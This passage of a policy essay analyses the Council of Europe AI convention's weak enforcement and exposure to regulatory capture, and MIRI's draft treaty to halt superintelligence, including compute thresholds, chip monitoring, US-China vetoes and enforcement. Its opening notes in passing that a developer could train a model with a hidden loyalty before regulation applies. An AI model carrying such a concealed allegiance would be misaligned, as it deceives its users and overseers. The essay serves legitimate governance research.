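Paragraph 3 exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A developer could therefore train a model with a hidden loyalty without the convention applying at that stage.

### Two ratifications

By 1 December 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe had listed no further ratifications by late November.

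Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* explains that the convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have agreed to be bound. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from members. It cannot enter into force before spring 2027. The tobacco treaty took effect 21 months after its adoption, even though it needed 40 ratifications, while the AI convention is still not in force more than 30 months after its own adoption.

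China has not signed, so the convention currently binds neither of the countries where most frontier developers are based. The EU's ratification could still affect American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, but the AI Act already covers them.

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will examine how well members are carrying it out. It can make recommendations and hold public hearings. Governments will have to submit reports and set up independent bodies at home to oversee compliance. But the conference will have no inspectors and cannot impose fines, and its members may be reluctant to criticise one another for exemptions they use themselves.

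Under this light structure, the central conference will have too little power to be worth capturing. But each national government will decide most of what the treaty means in practice, so companies can concentrate on the governments most open to persuasion, and a government that wants looser limits on itself will mostly decide for itself how the treaty applies to it.

### Rules for the people who write the rules

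The AI convention has no equivalent of Article 5.3. It encourages governments to consult a wide range of interested groups on important questions about AI and requires national oversight bodies to be independent. But it does not regulate officials' contacts with developers or the jobs officials take after leaving government.

The Council of Europe itself has gone further in working with the industry. In October 2026, it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) describes the agreement's purpose as promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Microsoft may have useful expertise, and the agreement is not evidence that it has influenced the convention. But the WHO's rules forbid the WHO to work with tobacco companies at all, and the convention's members are supposed to oversee Microsoft's products. The Council could reduce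 the conflict of interest by publishing the full agreement and any payments, and by keeping staff who work on the partnership out of the treaty's monitoring.

A conflict-of-interest clause would do the most good if governments agreed on it before drafting the treaty. Article 5.3 could not protect the negotiations that produced it, although it has applied to the tobacco treaty's later guidelines and to a 2012 protocol on smuggling. When the AI convention enters into force, its text will already contain the choice about companies and the security exemptions, and changing them will require its members' agreement.

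Negotiators of a future AI treaty could adopt rules of conduct on the first day. Delegations could exclude anyone a frontier developer employs or pays. Developers could instead answer technical questions in writing, with only dangerous details kept secret. Every proposed amendment could carry the names of the government that made it and any company or group that suggested the wording, so that researchers could trace a company's request to a changed clause.

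Such rules would miss a government that already shared its companies' aims, or that wanted an exemption for its own surveillance. The tobacco guidelines' rule on state-owned companies could be adapted to close part of this gap. A government that owns part of a developer, or depends on one for its army, would have to declare that interest before its delegates vote on inspections or exemptions. The case for these safeguards is stronger for proposed treaties on superintelligence, because some of them would give an international body far more power than the Conference of the Parties will have.

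## Draft agreements to limit superintelligence, and who would control them

Some researchers want governments to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks) until someone can show how to build it safely. One country could defeat the ban by breaking it in secret, so a treaty would need much stronger inspection and enforcement than the Council of Europe's convention has. Governments would have to decide whether one world body or several should hold those powers, and who would control them.

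### One world body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew lessons from the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. One argument for a single body is that it can have more political power. The World Trade Organization's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking them. Separate bodies may also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. A single body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters to poor countries and campaign groups that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings.

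Speed is an argument against a central body, because talks among more countries can take longer. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months, whereas the round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body can also adapt badly to change and leave nothing in its place if it fails. Strict rules discourage countries from joining. Negotiators gave the Paris climate agreement few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval.

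Forum shopping, taking an issue to the institution most likely to give the desired answer, can help or harm. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. But campaigners against landmines got their ban by moving to a new forum.

Capture is possible whether one body sets the rules or many do. Cihon and colleagues point out that a central body lowers lobbyists' costs by giving them a single target, but that powerful interests can afford to send people to many bodies while smaller groups cannot. The case for a single limit is stronger for superintelligence than for most AI policy, because one country with lax rules could endanger all the others. This danger does not justify centralising rules on hiring software or privacy.

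Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain why governments may not agree on common rules. They model regulation as a game in stages. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. The government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies can then leave the market. Governments also compete for AI investment, so companies can play them off against each other. If rules differ and markets stay open, companies can practise regulatory arbitrage. If countries insist on their own rules regardless of the consequences, developers have to build a separate product for each market and lose economies of scale.

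National AI rules could develop in four ways. Countries may keep different rules and accept some evasion, or harmonise their rules by treaty. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when its rules led Apple to adopt USB-C chargers worldwide. Or each country may close itself off. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues expect something near the last outcome, with some cooperation where the benefits are clear. They suggest that harmonisation would begin among countries with similar interests, but a limit on superintelligence would need agreement between rivals. They also warn that companies might persuade governments everywhere to harmonise on very light rules, in which case a treaty would spread regulatory capture instead of preventing it.

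### A draft treaty in fifteen articles

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It contains the treaty text and a commentary on each article. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

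The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. The agreement would limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
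|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques | About 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than 2 years |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

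Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The limit would also keep illegal training slow. With the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use half of that. At that rate, 16 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and take about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach 10^24 operations. Linking several small clusters could make training faster, so the draft treats linked chips as one cluster and restricts research into distributed training.

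### Watching chips, and the limits of watching them

Governments can monitor AI chips because the chips are expensive, specialised and hard to make. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of their main processors. Only ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced processors, and two or three companies supply most of the necessary memory. China has begun to build its own supply chain, which would make monitoring harder. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

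Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use a lot of land and power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. Clusters between the registration limit of 16 chips and 100 are therefore the weakest part of the system, and the draft relies on sales records, police work and whistleblowers to detect them.

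Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors could also use cameras, monitor power use and rerun declared jobs. Devices inside the chips might eventually replace resident inspectors, but versions that could resist tampering by a capable government might take two to five years to develop.

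A fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years it would be a ninth of the original amount, so 16 chips could do in 81 days what had previously taken two years. To preserve the original two-year delay, governments would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to about two, and a year later to less than one. They would then be monitoring ordinary consumers' computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold by itself.

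Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit to make up for better algorithms. The MIRI draft allows this too, and also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, according to the draft's commentary. Monitoring that many people is feasible, but someone outside that group who needs little hardware might develop a new method. The restrictions would also reach well beyond companies, since the draft forbids teaching or publishing prohibited research.

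### Who could capture the Executive Council

The council could raise the limit on training only if both the United States and China agreed. A company that wanted looser rules would have to win over both governments, which is good protection against openly weakening the treaty. But better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so the council would have to keep lowering the limit, and one captured government could prevent that. The director-general could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. If one government blocked every reduction for a year, the limit would allow models that would have needed three times as much computation a year earlier.

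The two founders could also block inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's order, but the order needs consensus, and the draft does not require a member to abstain when the site is on its own territory. The United States and China would keep spying on each other and would have inspectors at declared sites. But surprise inspections matter most at undeclared sites, so a veto would do the most damage there. Military and intelligence data centres might also get lighter inspection, which would give each government a reason to call its most advanced work sensitive.

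The draft's strict rules could also lead to capture. Companies that trained large models before the treaty could go on selling them, while new companies could not legally train models of the same size. Stigler argued that industries want the state to control entry, and this rule would do so almost completely. Existing chip makers would gain similarly, because the draft restricts the design of better AI chips and lets the council cap production. These companies would probably still oppose the treaty, since investors value them for products they have yet to build. But once it was in force, they would have good reason to lobby to keep new competitors out, even after the danger had passed.

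Other countries could do little to prevent any of this. They could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could amend the treaty without their consent. The council's members would also supply the regular budget, so either founder could weaken the technical body by withholding money.

### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, shows that an unequal arrangement can last. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspections. The five promise to pursue disarmament but still have their weapons. They also hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, where each can veto sanctions or military action against itself or an ally.

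The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew, and kept its weapons despite Security Council sanctions. A few failures may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, because other countries can deter their use, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, even one failure would be intolerable.

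The MIRI draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty in that the United States and China would have to obey the same limits on training as everyone else, but it is less fair in who controls inspections. The draft models its council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members, none with a veto, and can find a country in breach by majority vote. In 2006 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3. The council would start with two members, each with a veto.

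### Voting rules, sunset clauses and withdrawal

A larger council with different voting rules for different decisions would reduce the problem. Loosening the limit could still require consensus, while ordering an inspection could require, say, five votes out of seven, so a government would need two allies to block one. The United States and China might refuse to join a council that could outvote them, and the treaty would be close to useless without them. They might accept majority voting for a few inspections a year more readily than for the limit itself.

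Cihon and colleagues suggest sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless governments renew them, as one way to keep a central body from becoming rigid. The MIRI draft has no end date and is meant to last until the danger has passed, which might require years of proven success in making AI systems safe. If the treaty expired automatically, one captured government could end all of it by declining to renew. Governments could instead apply sunset clauses only to the powers most open to abuse, such as monitoring researchers, and leave the limit on training in place.

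A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. This would stop a country from building up hardware as a member and then leaving to race ahead. It would also trap smaller countries in a system that the two founders could run for their own benefit. The founders would be much harder to hold to the agreement. In 2019, for example, the United States left a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips. These would discourage withdrawal, but in a war or a trade dispute either side could use them to cripple the other's hospitals and banks.

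### An enforcer strong enough to fear

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would let a country sabotage another's AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would need credible evidence and would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Either could attack a competitor's data centre on weak evidence and face no penalty under the treaty. Powerful countries already carry out similar attacks without a treaty. Israel and the United States, for example, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The draft's rules might restrain some attacks, but they could also make others look lawful.

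Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because control of an aligned superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. That reply is in tension with their main argument, because they think developers are unlikely to solve alignment in time, and an unaligned system would not obey a would-be dictator. If they are right, the case for the treaty rests on the risk of human extinction, which may justify a powerful enforcer. A reader who doubts the risks of both extinction and control by a few people has little reason to accept one.

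Narrow powers would make the enforcer less dangerous whichever view is right. Inspectors do not need to read users' conversations to count chips and check what those chips are running. The draft already forbids inspectors to remove data from training sites. A court or panel outside the council could also hear complaints from researchers and companies, but the draft provides for neither. Without one, an official could classify a critic's work as prohibited research, and the critic could appeal only to the body that had banned it.

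### Where diplomacy stands

No government has proposed a treaty of this kind. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can limit what a country or company builds. Chatham House says that because the UN relies on consensus, its agreements tend to contain only what the least willing country will accept.

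The United States and China discussed AI in May 2024 and then held no direct talks on AI safety for two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

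The governments agreed to less than the dialogue's name suggests. Neither government's statement mentions a limit on training or any inspections. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026)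 had recommended a roughly similar, modest exchange of technical practices that leaves export controls and open models off the agenda. Such an exchange could still build some of the trust and technical knowledge that inspections would need.

Inspections remain the main obstacle. Chatham House judged, before the September agreement, that China could not accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States had no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty. The MIRI draft would require both countries to show inspectors all the code and data behind every medium-sized training run. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when refusing to cooperate does more harm than cooperating. Governments in a hurry would probably start from whatever text was ready, and large developers can afford to have one prepared. Public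 drafts such as MIRI's let other people look for flaws, like the founders' veto over inspections, before governments have to negotiate in a crisis.
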